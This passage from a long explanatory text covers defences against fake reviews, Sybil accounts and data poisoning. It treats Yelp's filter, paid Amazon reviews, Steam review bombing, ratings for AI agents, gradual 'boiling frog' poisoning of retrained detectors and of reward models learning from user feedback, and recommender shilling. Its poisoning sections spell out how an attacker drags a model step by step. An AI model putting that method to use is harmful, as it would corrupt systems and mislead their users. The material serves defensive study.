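| Pairs of words in the review | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Reviewer's behaviour | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Three quarters of the reviewers with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of the other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day.

These figures measure agreement with Yelp's filter, which may not be the same as catching fakes. If the filter wrongly suppresses enthusiastic people who write ten short reviews after a holiday, a classifier that learns to make the same mistake is scored as correct. Yelp acknowledged that its filter catches some honest reviews and considered that better than having no filter.

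The test also used equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. For hotels, the behavioural classifier caught about 85% of the filtered reviews and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. If those rates held on the full set, where only 14% of reviews were filtered, more than half of the reviews it flagged would be apparently honest ones that Yelp had accepted. Giving flagged reviews a lower weight would therefore do less damage than deleting them.

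Mukherjee and colleagues left out other parts of an account's history, including its activity, its friends and the votes its reviews had received, because the filter itself affects them. Readers rarely see a filtered review, so it gets few votes, and a spammer whose reviews keep disappearing tends to abandon the account. An operator that computes reputation from these records is partly measuring its own past decisions, and an honest user whom the filter once misjudged has trouble regaining a good reputation. Gmail's sender score had a similar feedback loop.

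Large language models have since made review text even weaker evidence, because by 2025 anyone with a chatbot could produce long, fluent reviews that differ from one another. In the Yelp study, leaving out review length reduced accuracy for hotels from 84.8% to 79.7%, more than leaving out any of the other four behavioural features. Most reviewers with filtered reviews averaged at most 135 words, while 92% of the others averaged more than 200. A spammer can now simply ask a chatbot for longer reviews that don't repeat phrases. But using a chatbot does not hide that an account has posted six reviews in one day.

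Yelp and Amazon describe how they weight reviews only in general terms, and neither publishes the weights. Yelp sorts reviews into recommended and not recommended, based on its assessment of the review's quality and the reviewer's reliability and activity. Only recommended reviews count toward a business's star rating. Amazon says that its star rating isn't a simple average and that it considers how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the item on Amazon.

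### Reviews from paid customers

Amazon's attention to purchases is reasonable, since Fei and colleagues considered the "Verified Purchase" label their most reliable feature. But sellers have found a way around it. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit customers to buy a product, post a five-star review, and get their money back through PayPal. Because they observed this recruitment directly, they didn't have to guess from the reviews which sellers had bought them.

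During part of 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each. Sellers posted search terms and a photograph rather than links, which Amazon might have traced. Research assistants picked posts roughly at random, searched Amazon with the same terms, and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. They used the dates of the first and last posts about each product to estimate when its campaign began and ended. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales ranks.

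The sellers' instructions undermine each of the three signals. Sellers typically asked reviewers to wait ten days after the purchase, which makes the reviews look less like an immediate response to a campaign. The reviewers were separate people with their own homes and devices, so they had little in common for a group detector to find. Sellers accepted only Americans with an Amazon account and a history of past reviews, so the false opinions came from accounts with real histories.

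Few of the products were new or badly rated. They already averaged 4.4 stars and had a median of 45 reviews when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers. After recruitment began, the average rating of each week's new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and stayed high for more than a month. Sales rose too. To measure how much of that rise the reviews caused, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews en masse. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period did not get the boost, and comparing them with the others showed that the manipulation had caused a significant increase in sales.

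Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews. The deletions appeared well targeted, but they came on average more than 100 days after the reviews were posted, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days. Deleting a review corrects the average rating but can't undo purchases made in the meantime. When the campaigns ended, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for young products, which suggests that many of those buyers felt misled.

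He and colleagues also calculated when a fake review pays for itself. The number of additional genuine sales it must generate is

Q = (1 − λ + t + f + c) ÷ (λ − c)

where λ is the seller's margin before fees as a share of the price, t is sales tax (6.56%), f is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission (8% or 15% for most products). The numerator is the cost of giving away one item and the denominator is the profit on selling one, both as fractions of the price. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, with a commission of 8%, a fake review costs the seller about $19 and pays off after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 sales. Shoddy goods with high margins therefore benefit most.

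By the same arithmetic, a purchase requirement discourages attacks on rivals. Someone who wants to post a verified one-star review of a competitor's $25 product has to pay the full price, most of which goes to the competitor, and any customers the review drives away may buy from somebody else. The requirement is therefore better at preventing fake negative reviews of competitors than fake positive reviews of a seller's own products.

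*Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) proposed another approach, which converts each rating into a rank among all the ratings that person has given and sets a provable limit on the combined weight of one person's accounts. A five-star rating then counts for less from someone who gives everything five stars than from someone who rarely does. The conversion makes buying ratings from random people less useful, because most of them have rated very little. It also weakens the ratings of honest beginners for the same reason. In Yelp data from two cities, only 15% of users had written more than five reviews.

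### Review bombing on Steam

On Steam, Valve's store for computer games, a sudden burst of hostile reviews often comes from real customers. Only people with a game in their Steam library can review it. Players sometimes use their reviews to protest something, such as an update or a developer's public remarks. When many of them do this at once, it is called review bombing.

Valve first responded in September 2017 by adding a histogram of positive and negative reviews over time to each game's page. It left the score unchanged. A shopper could see that a game with two years of good reviews had received a burst of bad ones in a single week, and read that week's reviews to find out why.

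In March 2019 Valve went further and began to exclude some of these bursts from the score. Software monitors every game for unusual review activity but doesn't try to determine the cause. It alerts a team at Valve, which investigates whether the reviews are about something unrelated to how happy a future buyer would be with the game. If so, the team marks the period as off-topic, and reviews from that period no longer count toward the score. The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to include them in the score. Because Valve marks a whole period, ordinary reviews posted during it are excluded too.

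Deciding what is off-topic is difficult. After debate, Valve chose to treat complaints about copy protection and changes to licence terms as off-topic, even though some players care a great deal about these issues.

The protest over *Helldivers 2* in May 2024 shows how hard it is to draw that line. On May 3 Sony, the game's publisher, announced that people playing on Steam would have to link a PlayStation Network account. Sony had sold the game in many countries where it did not offer the network, so some customers faced losing access to a game they had paid for. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews within days. Sony dropped the requirement within three days of announcing it.

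Reviews from a genuine protest can arrive as fast as those from an attack. Suppose two games normally get 50 reviews a day and each suddenly gets 5,000, nearly all negative. One set comes from a rival's fake accounts and the other from customers who can no longer play. A detector that uses only the times and ratings gets the same data in both cases, so it must give the same result. Lowering its threshold flags more attacks, but also more protests.

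Adding the other signals from Xie and colleagues might not help much. A protest changes the average rating and the number of reviews, and it may well attract first-time reviewers. The discount for similar inputs can do even more harm. With a correlation of only 0.05 between reviews, the survey formula for correlated reports gives 200,000 reviews the weight of about 20 independent ones. The players' reviews were similar because the same announcement affected them all, and a prospective buyer needed to know that. The discount would make sense if the players had instead copied one another's mistake.

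A rule like CopyCatch would be less likely to flag this protest, because it needs several shared targets and the players had only one. But if a publisher imposed the same requirement on five games, its most loyal customers might review all five in a single week, and the rule could wrongly flag them as a ring.

Proof of ownership separates the two cases, as long as the attacker hasn't bought copies of the game. It shows that the reviewers are real customers, but account evidence can't show more than that. Whether an account requirement is relevant to a game's score depends on what the score is for, so Valve's approach of having software flag bursts and people make the decision seems right. But human review takes time, and a store that updates scores continuously has to decide what to display before its staff have read anything. The 2017 histogram is useful here because it lets shoppers see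 the burst without the store having to judge it.

### What a verified account costs

Requiring a purchase is an expensive way to check that someone is real, and most platforms use phone numbers instead. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, they usually text a one-time password, and there is a thriving market in receiving these messages for other people. The paper introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the market's prices. The index covers more than 500 platforms, including Amazon, Spotify and TikTok, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. SIM farms supply the market, using large numbers of SIM cards to mass-produce accounts.

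Min (2025) reported that a verification cost as little as 8 cents when the index launched in December 2025. Prices depended on the country and the platform. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* put the price at nearly $5 in Japan and around $3 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and more tightly regulated. With an American number, a verification cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X.

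At these prices, giving new accounts less weight costs an attacker little. The table gives the cost of a 20% share in the earlier spam-filter example.

| Price of one verification | 100 accounts at full weight | 1,000 new accounts at a weight of 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.08 | $8 | $80 |
| $3 | $300 | $3,000 |
| $5 | $500 | $5,000 |

If accounts cost 8 cents each and each one counts for a tenth as much, an attacker who needed 100 accounts now needs 1,000, which costs an extra $72. Stricter phone checks matter more, because raising the price of an account from 8 cents to $3 multiplies the attacker's cost by almost 40. They also burden honest people, particularly those who have no phone number of their own or share one with their family.

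The prices are for verifying an account, and a dealer can verify one today and sell it in a year. An age requirement therefore works mainly against attackers who act on impulse, such as someone angered by that morning's news. The operator can make it more expensive to hold accounts until they are old enough by occasionally asking for a new verification code, since someone who rented a phone number for one message may not be able to receive another.

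A purchase requirement costs far more to get round. The fake review in the $25 example cost about $19, roughly 240 times as much as the cheapest verification, and the seller has to pay again for each new review. But the requirement also gives less say to honest users who bought the product in another shop or received it as a present. Fei and colleagues noted that a review without Amazon's label may still come from someone who has used the product.

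### Ratings for AI agents

In January 2026, the developers of a protocol called ERC-8004 launched a public registry where AI agents can look up one another's reputations before doing business. It runs on blockchains, which are shared databases without a central operator. Anyone with a wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account, can rate an agent without a purchase, deposit or previous contact. The only restriction on reviewers is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate that agent, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet.

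Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of the roughly 155,000 ratings posted on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to May 13, 2026. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain had no attached evidence of a payment or a completed task. Posting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BSC and 0.3 cents on Base, so even an 8-cent phone check would have been a considerable obstacle by comparison.

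The registry can return the plain average of an agent's ratings, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker needs to post only one rating, with the value

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 prevents this, but most agents have so few ratings that one more can still shift their average. On every chain, the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

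To find Sybil accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced the wallet that first funded each reviewer and grouped reviewers with the same source. This method measures source diversity by where reviewers' money came from instead of how they behave, so varying the wording or timing of ratings doesn't help the attacker. They then recalculated the agents' scores without the flagged reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
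|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without any rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BSC and Base, removing the flagged reviewers left most agents with no reputation to correct. Some of those reviewers may have been honest, since accounts funded from the same source aren't necessarily controlled by the same person. A service might pay the first fees for many unrelated customers, for example. But the largest groups also showed other signs of automation, such as going through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and tags. Even if the method flagged too many reviewers, few of the remaining ratings had any supporting evidence.

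An operator who removes Sybil ratings has to decide what to show in their place. "No ratings" is accurate, but it makes a good agent whose only reviews came from a Sybil group look like one nobody has used. Leaving the ratings up would reward whoever bought them. Xiong and colleagues recommended replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, capping the influence of each funding source instead of each wallet, and requiring every rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task. They also proposed that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the money at stake. On Base, the median agent whose payments they could trace had received only 70 cents in total, which was still 259 times the price of the rating needed to change its score.

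## Slow poisoning of models that keep retraining

An attacker can evade a burst detector by working slowly. When a model keeps learning from new inputs, each update changes what it treats as normal, so an input that would have looked strange in January may look ordinary in June. The attacker sends slightly odd inputs, waits for the model to learn from them, and then sends slightly odder ones. A limit on how fast inputs arrive stops only fast attacks, so it gives attackers a reason to work slowly.

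Much of the research comes from network security, where anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic deviates from it. Normal traffic changes over time, so operators have to retrain them. Nobody labels the traffic beforehand, so anyone who can send traffic through the network can contribute training data.

### A detector retrained every week

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the poisoning of a detector that monitors traffic volumes on the links of a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. Traffic volumes on different links normally rise and fall together in a few ways, and the detector raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit these patterns, as when someone floods a target in a denial-of-service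 attack.

To hide a future flood, the attacker adds useless traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take, varying the amount widely from moment to moment. Since PCA captures variation, the retrained detector treats large swings on that route as normal.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) details the experiments, which used traffic from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. They simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of a test week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one compromised site raised this to 28% with a week of chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. With the same amount of chaff, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38%.

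The slow version of the attack spreads the chaff over several weeks. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call it "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water gradually getting hotter. Each week, the operator discards whatever the current detector flags and trains the next detector on the rest. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it by a fixed percentage every week.

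Nelson tested weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates significantly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper on the same attack, reports that growth of 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the detector.

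The detector rejected a significant amount of chaff only during the first weeks of the 15% schedule. After that, it had learned from so much chaff that it could no longer recognise more of it. Nelson ran these multi-week tests on simulated traffic with a stable overall pattern, because the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next on the real data, even without an attack. Stable traffic should help the detector, so a real network is probably vulnerable too, but the exact success rates may differ.

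Comparing each new detector with its predecessor would have helped little, because consecutive versions differ only slightly. The dark launches that Bursztein recommended for spam filters have the same weakness if the operator compares only consecutive versions. An operator can also compare the new version with one from several months earlier. Chaff that grows 5% a week reaches about 2.7 times its initial level in 20 weeks, which should be easier to spot than a single week's increase. As with spam filters, this comparison will also pick up legitimate changes.

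*Antidote* defends the detector by changing how it measures variation. PCA uses variance, which squares each deviation and so gives extreme values a lot of influence. The new detector uses the median distance of the values from their median, which an attacker can't move arbitrarily far without controlling half the data. According to Nelson, this roughly halved the attacker's success in the one-week attacks and made the detector only slightly worse on clean data.

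Some detectors may be harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied detectors for industrial control systems that use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. They flag an input as suspicious when the network reproduces it badly. On one industrial data set, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks, even though it kept training on new data. One possible reason is that there isn't always a series of small steps toward the attacker's target that the detector would accept. Ten attacks on one data set are too few to show that neural networks are generally safe.

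### How far an attacker can drag an average

Such steps are always available against a simpler detector, so it is possible to calculate how much effort an attack takes. This detector averages its past inputs and accepts a new input only if it lies within a fixed radius of that average. An attacker who wants to move the average places each input at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Each input moves the average a little, and the accepted region moves with it, so the next input can go slightly farther.

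If the detector keeps all its data, each input moves the average less than the one before, because there is more data to outweigh. Nelson and Joseph proved in 2006 that an attacker who faces n initial inputs and wants to move the average by D radii needs at least

n × (e^D − 1)

inputs, so the cost grows exponentially with the distance.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies detectors that keep only a fixed number of inputs. Each attack input moves such a detector's average by the same amount, and an attacker needs only n × D of them. The table shows the result for a detector with 1,000 initial inputs.

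| Distance moved | Attack inputs if the detector keeps everything | Attack inputs if it keeps only 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Long memory is therefore a strong defence, but it also makes the detector slow to adapt to genuine changes. If honest inputs change after the first 100,000, the average needs another 100,000 to move halfway to the new value. A detector that remembers only the latest 1,000 inputs reaches the new value after 1,000.

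Kloft and Laskov also tried to make short memory safer by choosing which old input to discard. Their detector discarded the one most similar to the new input, which should keep its collection more varied. In simulations, the attacker still made steady progress. When the data had many dimensions, that progress was even faster than against a detector that kept a moving average.

The frequency of retraining matters too. Between two retrainings the accepted region stays where it is, so the attacker's inputs can't go beyond its current edge. For a detector that keeps everything and retrains T times during the attack, Nelson and Joseph's bound becomes

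n × (1 − D ÷ T)^(−T) − n

If a detector starts with 1,000 inputs, an attacker needs at least 15,000 attack inputs to move its average by 2 radii over 4 retrainings, about 8,300 over 10 retrainings, and about 6,400 if the detector retrains after every input. Waiting longer between updates therefore forces the attacker to use more inputs, and it also gives the operator time to inspect the data.

### Honest inputs pull the average back

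These bounds assume that every input during the attack comes from the attacker. Usually, honest inputs also keep arriving and pull the average back toward its correct position.

Suppose that an estimate moves a fraction h of the way toward each input it accepts, and that the model rejects inputs farther than r from the current estimate. Honest inputs average zero. The attacker supplies a share p of the inputs and always places them at distance r ahead of the estimate. When the estimate has already drifted by d, the next input moves it on average by

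h × [p × r − (1 − p) × d]

The attacker's push stays the same throughout, while the honest pull gets stronger as the estimate drifts. The two balance when

d = p × r ÷ (1 − p)

An attacker who controls 5% of the inputs can shift the estimate by about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. To get the model to accept something at a distance of 1.2r, the attacker has to shift the estimate by 0.2r, which takes a sixth of all inputs. Kloft and Laskov proved the same limit for the moving average and found that simulated attacks followed it closely.

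The step size h determines how soon the estimate reaches this limit, but doesn't change the limit itself. With p = 5% and h = 0.01, the drift covers 95% of the distance after 314 inputs. With h = 0.001, it takes 3,152. A smaller step size gives the operator more time to notice the attack, but if nobody notices it, the eventual damage is the same.

The derivation assumes that the model accepts all honest inputs, which becomes less realistic as the estimate drifts. With p = 20%, the estimate moves to 0.25r, and the model begins to reject honest inputs that lie more than 0.75r out on the opposite side. The estimate can then drift farther because fewer honest inputs pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered a safeguard that restores an earlier safe version when the model rejects more than a set fraction of honest inputs. If that fraction is 1% and the attacker's share is 5%, the limit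 rises only from 0.053r to 0.063r. The operator needs some inputs known to be honest, much like Bursztein's golden dataset, to measure how many the model rejects.

The limit disappears once the attacker supplies more than half the inputs. The table uses h = 0.01 and assumes all honest inputs are exactly at zero.

| Attacker's share | Point where push and pull balance | Inputs until drift passes r |
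|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.05r | never |
| 20% | 0.25r | never |
| 60% | 1.5r | 275 |
| 75% | 3r | 162 |
| 90% | 9r | 118 |

During a surge in which 90% of the inputs come from the attacker, the drift passes r after about 118 inputs. From then on the model rejects the honest inputs as anomalies and learns only from the attacker, so the estimate keeps moving for as long as the attack continues instead of settling at 9r. When the surge ends, the honest inputs are still too far from the estimate for the model to accept them, so they can't bring it back.

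A cap on the share of inputs that any group can contribute in a given period prevents this, provided that the period is short compared with the model's memory, which is roughly 1 ÷ h inputs. Suppose that h = 0.01, the model receives 10,000 inputs a day, and a group may supply 5% of each day's inputs. The group can send its 500 inputs one after another and move the estimate by 5r before any honest input arrives. If the cap instead applies to every block of 100 inputs, the group's longest possible run is 10 inputs, five at the end of one block and five at the start of the next, which moves the estimate by 0.1r.

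The cap also has to be a share of the inputs, not a fixed number. If a group can send 50 inputs an hour, it supplies less than 5% of the total when 1,000 honest inputs arrive, but half when only 50 arrive at four in the morning. Shares can also differ greatly between topics. Someone who sends 0.1% of a chatbot's feedback may send 90% of its feedback about a small town or an obscure medicine. If the model can change its answers on that topic without changing much else, the share for that topic matters more than the overall share. SpamBayes had a similar weakness with rare words, which few honest emails contained.

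A cap on a group of accounts, like a per-account cap, fails if the attacker's accounts look independent, and a slow attacker has plenty of time to make them look that way.

### Old data as an anchor

Neural networks that train quickly on recent data can lose abilities they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a simple case, a running average that gives each new input a weight of h = 0.01, an input keeps 37% of its original weight after 100 more inputs and less than 1% after 459. Forgetting lets a model adapt as the world changes, but it also removes the honest evidence that would have kept an attack from shifting the model.

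A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples into each update. If a fraction q of the training inputs are trusted stored examples and an attacker supplies a share p of the new ones, the attacker's share of all inputs falls to p × (1 − q). In the 90% surge, replaying one trusted example for every new input reduces this share to 45%. By the same calculation, the drift then settles at about 0.82r, so the system still accepts typical honest inputs, which can bring the estimate back after the surge.

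Replay works only if the stored examples are clean. If the operator fills the store with a random sample of recently accepted inputs, the attacker's inputs get in too. Over time, the store contains the same share of poison as the incoming data, and the model eventually drifts as far as it would have without replay. The model also keeps training on a stored poisoned example after the account that sent it has reached its cap, so the operator should count each reuse toward that account's influence. When removing bad inputs, the operator also has to delete them from the store, or the model will learn them again through replay.

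An operator can keep the store clean by checking examples and holding them back before they enter it, but the stored examples will then be older. Old examples limit how far the estimate can move, whether the new inputs are honest or part of an attack. If half the training inputs come from a store centred on zero, and the new inputs are all honest reports of 0.8r, the estimate stops at 0.4r. Huang and colleagues described the same dilemma for models that keep all their past data, and considered secure retraining an open problem.

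Another kind of anchor fixes the rejection rule by measuring distance from a centre calculated on trusted data instead of from the current estimate. The attacker's inputs then can't move outward with the estimate, and the drift settles at p × r, where p is the attacker's share of the inputs and r is the rejection radius. Even with 90% of the inputs, the attacker can't move the estimate farther than 0.9r. However, the model will also reject genuine changes larger than r until someone updates the centre. If the operator updates it automatically from recent inputs, the attacker can move the centre too.

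### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Someone poisoning a deployed model can watch how it responds and adjust the next input. Most mathematical guarantees against poisoning cover a weaker attacker, who alters a dataset once before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a guarantee, or certificate, against attackers who adapt. It focuses on language models fine-tuned on feedback from users who may not be trustworthy.

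Their method treats the attack as a game that continues indefinitely. The current values of the model's parameters are the state of the game, and each poisoned input is a move. The certificate is an upper limit on the average damage in the long run, whatever the attacker's strategy. To calculate it, one assigns a number λ to every possible state and finds the largest value, over all states and permitted inputs, of

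damage in this state + expected λ after the next update − λ now

In the long run the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average of this expression equals the average damage. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the expression's maximum is an upper bound on the average damage. Bounding the damage from an endless sequence of moves therefore only requires analyzing a single update.

For example, in the running average, let the damage be the drift d, and let λ be d ÷ [h × (1 − p)]. If the attacker sends the most harmful permitted input, λ changes on average by p × r ÷ (1 − p) − d. Adding the damage d to this change gives p × r ÷ (1 − p) in every state. This is the same limit as before, but it now covers attackers who change their strategy as they go, as long as the model still accepts the honest inputs.

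For more complicated models, a computer has to search for a λ that gives a low limit. Bose and colleagues did this for averages and for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. The certificate then helps an operator choose settings such as the step size and the strength of regularisation, which limits how far the weights drift by continually pulling them toward zero. The operator tries different settings on related tasks and picks those that give a good balance between ordinary accuracy and a low limit.

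In one set of tests, Bose and colleagues chose settings using pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then trained a classifier to distinguish 1 from 7 while an attacker controlled between 1% and 5% of the inputs. All three attacks they tried did less damage than the certificate's limit. A valid certificate has to pass this test, but the result doesn't show how close the limit is to the damage from the worst possible attack, since a cleverer attacker might do more damage than these three attacks did.

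They also tested reward learning. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers can use its predictions to train a chatbot. The researchers took prompts and responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset that scores each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. They ran each prompt and response through the language model BERT, reduced the output to 30 features, and trained separate linear reward models for helpfulness and correctness on those features, one example at a time. With badly chosen settings, the reward models had high certificates and were vulnerable to the attacks the researchers tried. Settings with lower certificates made them more robust.

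Operators who retrain a small reward model on new ratings can use this result to compare settings before an attack happens. The result doesn't extend to the chatbot trained with that reward model, and Bose and colleagues left deep networks that learn from human feedback to future work. Large language models may also not behave like averages, since the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

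The certificate also assumes that every input has the same fixed chance of coming from the attacker. If an operator calculates the certificate for a 5% chance and a surge then raises the attacker's share of inputs to 90%, the guarantee no longer applies. Capping each group's share can keep the assumption true if the operator identifies the groups correctly.

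## Recommender systems: letting raters earn their influence

People often rate the items a recommender system suggests to them, and the operator can use those ratings to check whether earlier raters were right. As an alternative to capping groups of accounts, the operator can therefore start every account with almost no influence and let it earn more by improving predictions. An attacker's fake accounts then have little influence even if nobody detects them.

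### How fake profiles push an item

Collaborative filtering uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a person will like an item. In the nearest-neighbour version, the prediction is an average of those people's ratings, weighted by how closely their other ratings match the person's own. To promote a film, an attacker needs accounts that resemble many real users and give that film the top rating.

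Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested attacks on recommender systems by adding 25 to 100 fake users to a large set of film ratings. The simplest fake users gave random ratings, averaging 3.6 stars, to every film except the target. They rated so many films because nearest-neighbour methods give less weight to the similarity between users who have rated few films in common.

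Lam and Riedl expected films with few ratings to be easier to manipulate, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose four neighbours with a similarity of 0.8 gave a film an average of 2.5 stars. Ten fake accounts with a similarity of 0.5 could raise the predicted rating to 4.0 by each giving the film five stars. If 100 such neighbours had rated the film, the same fake accounts would raise it only to 2.65.

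A recommender's resistance to manipulation also depends on its algorithm. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found nearest-neighbour methods highly susceptible and two other classes of algorithm relatively robust. But attacks have also improved. Vo and Nguyen (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used a group of AI agents that adapt their fake profiles to the target recommender, and argued that defences may have to address whole campaigns instead of single profiles.

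A simple defence is to ignore new users' ratings at first. In *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, Lathia, Hailes and Capra retrained a recommender every week on samples of 10,000 Netflix users. In one week they added 100 fake users that each gave random ratings to about 10,000 films, which made predictions worse for the rest of the experiment. When the recommender ignored new users' ratings until they returned in a later week, the attack had no effect. New users still received recommendations in the meantime.

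Fake accounts can get past this rule by coming back. Lathia and colleagues therefore tested attacks that spread the same number of fake ratings over 10 to 100 weeks. Longer attacks did less damage, probably because more honest ratings arrived in the meantime. But under this rule, a fake account that has waited gets the same influence as an honest user.

### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that makes raters earn their influence through accuracy. They introduced it in 2007 and proved in 2008 that some loss of useful information from honest raters is unavoidable. The algorithm works alongside an ordinary recommender and keeps a reputation for each rater with respect to a target, which is one user or a group that receives identical recommendations.

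Let p be the current prediction, expressed as the probability that the target will like an item. A new rating arrives, and the recommender calculates the prediction q that it would make if it gave the rating full weight. The Influence Limiter moves the prediction only part of the way, depending on the rater's reputation R:

new prediction = p + min(R, 1) × (q − p)

Later the target rates the item, and the outcome is 1 if they liked it and 0 if they didn't. With squared error as the measure of loss, the reputation becomes

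new R = R + min(R, 1) × [(outcome − p)² − (outcome − q)²]

Suppose a rater has a reputation of 0.1, the prediction is 0.5, and the rating would move it to 0.9 at full weight. The prediction moves a tenth of the way, to 0.54. If the item proves good, the full move would have reduced the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01, so the rater's reputation rises by a tenth of 0.24, to 0.124. If the item proves bad, the full move would have increased the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, so the reputation falls by a tenth of 0.56, to 0.044.

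These changes differ from the rating's actual effect on the error:

| Outcome | Actual change in squared error | Change in reputation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Item is good | −0.0384 | +0.024 |
| Item is bad | +0.0416 | −0.056 |

The rater gains less reputation than a rating's improvement was worth and loses more than the damage a rating does. This is true of every rating because squared error is convex, meaning its curve bends upward.

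### Why the damage is bounded

The guarantee follows from this difference. Every unit of damage lowers a rater's reputation by at least one unit, and every unit of reputation gained requires at least one unit of improvement. Reputation can't fall below zero, because the error on an item is at most 1 and the rater stakes no more than R. A rater's total damage minus their total improvements therefore can't exceed their starting reputation.

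If the operator starts every account at c ÷ n, an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage, summed over all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each account starts at 0.001, and all 1,000 together can add no more error than one completely wrong prediction. The bound does not depend on the number of honest raters.

Fake accounts can't build their reputations by helping one another, either. Suppose two fakes with reputations of 0.1 both rate a good item whose current prediction is 0.5. One lowers the prediction to 0.46 so that the other can correct it. The saboteur loses 0.056 and the helper gains only 0.028. Some simpler trust scores lack this protection. *Is Trust Robust?* describes a recommender that scores people by how well they predict others' ratings. In that system, similar fake profiles confirm one another's predictions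 and end up with more weight than genuine users.

### What the guarantee costs honest raters

The recommender can't at first distinguish honest new accounts from dishonest ones, so it also discards most of the information in an honest newcomer's ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the total extra error from limiting an honest rater, across all the items they rate, grows at most in proportion to log(n ÷ c). They also proved that in the worst case any (n, c)-robust system must discard information of this order from each honest rater, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant factor.

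A large group of random guessers will almost certainly include some with excellent records. If a million fake accounts guess at random whether items are good or bad, about 977 of them will be right ten times in a row, and about one will be right twenty times in a row. Ten correct ratings therefore can't justify much influence in a system that has to withstand a million fakes. Each time the number of fakes doubles, it takes about one more correct rating to rule out luck.

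The table shows how long an honest rater takes to reach a reputation of 1, which gives full influence, when c = 1. In this example, every item's prediction starts at 0.5, and each rating would move it to 0.9 or 0.1 at full weight.

| Fake accounts to withstand | Starting reputation | Ratings needed if always right | Typical number if right 90% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.01 | 22 | 41 |
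| 1,000 | 0.001 | 33 | 62 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 65 | 124 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 97 | 186 |

Protecting against a billion fakes takes only three times as many ratings as protecting against a thousand, which is manageable for people who rate hundreds of films. But many people rate only a few, and they might never have a noticeable effect. Raters whose opinions are only slightly informative also wait much longer to have an effect. If each rating justifies moving the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, an honest rater typically needs about 1,350 ratings when the system protects against 1,000 fakes. If the number of possible fakes is unlimited, the system has to ignore all raters.

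### Behaving well and then cheating

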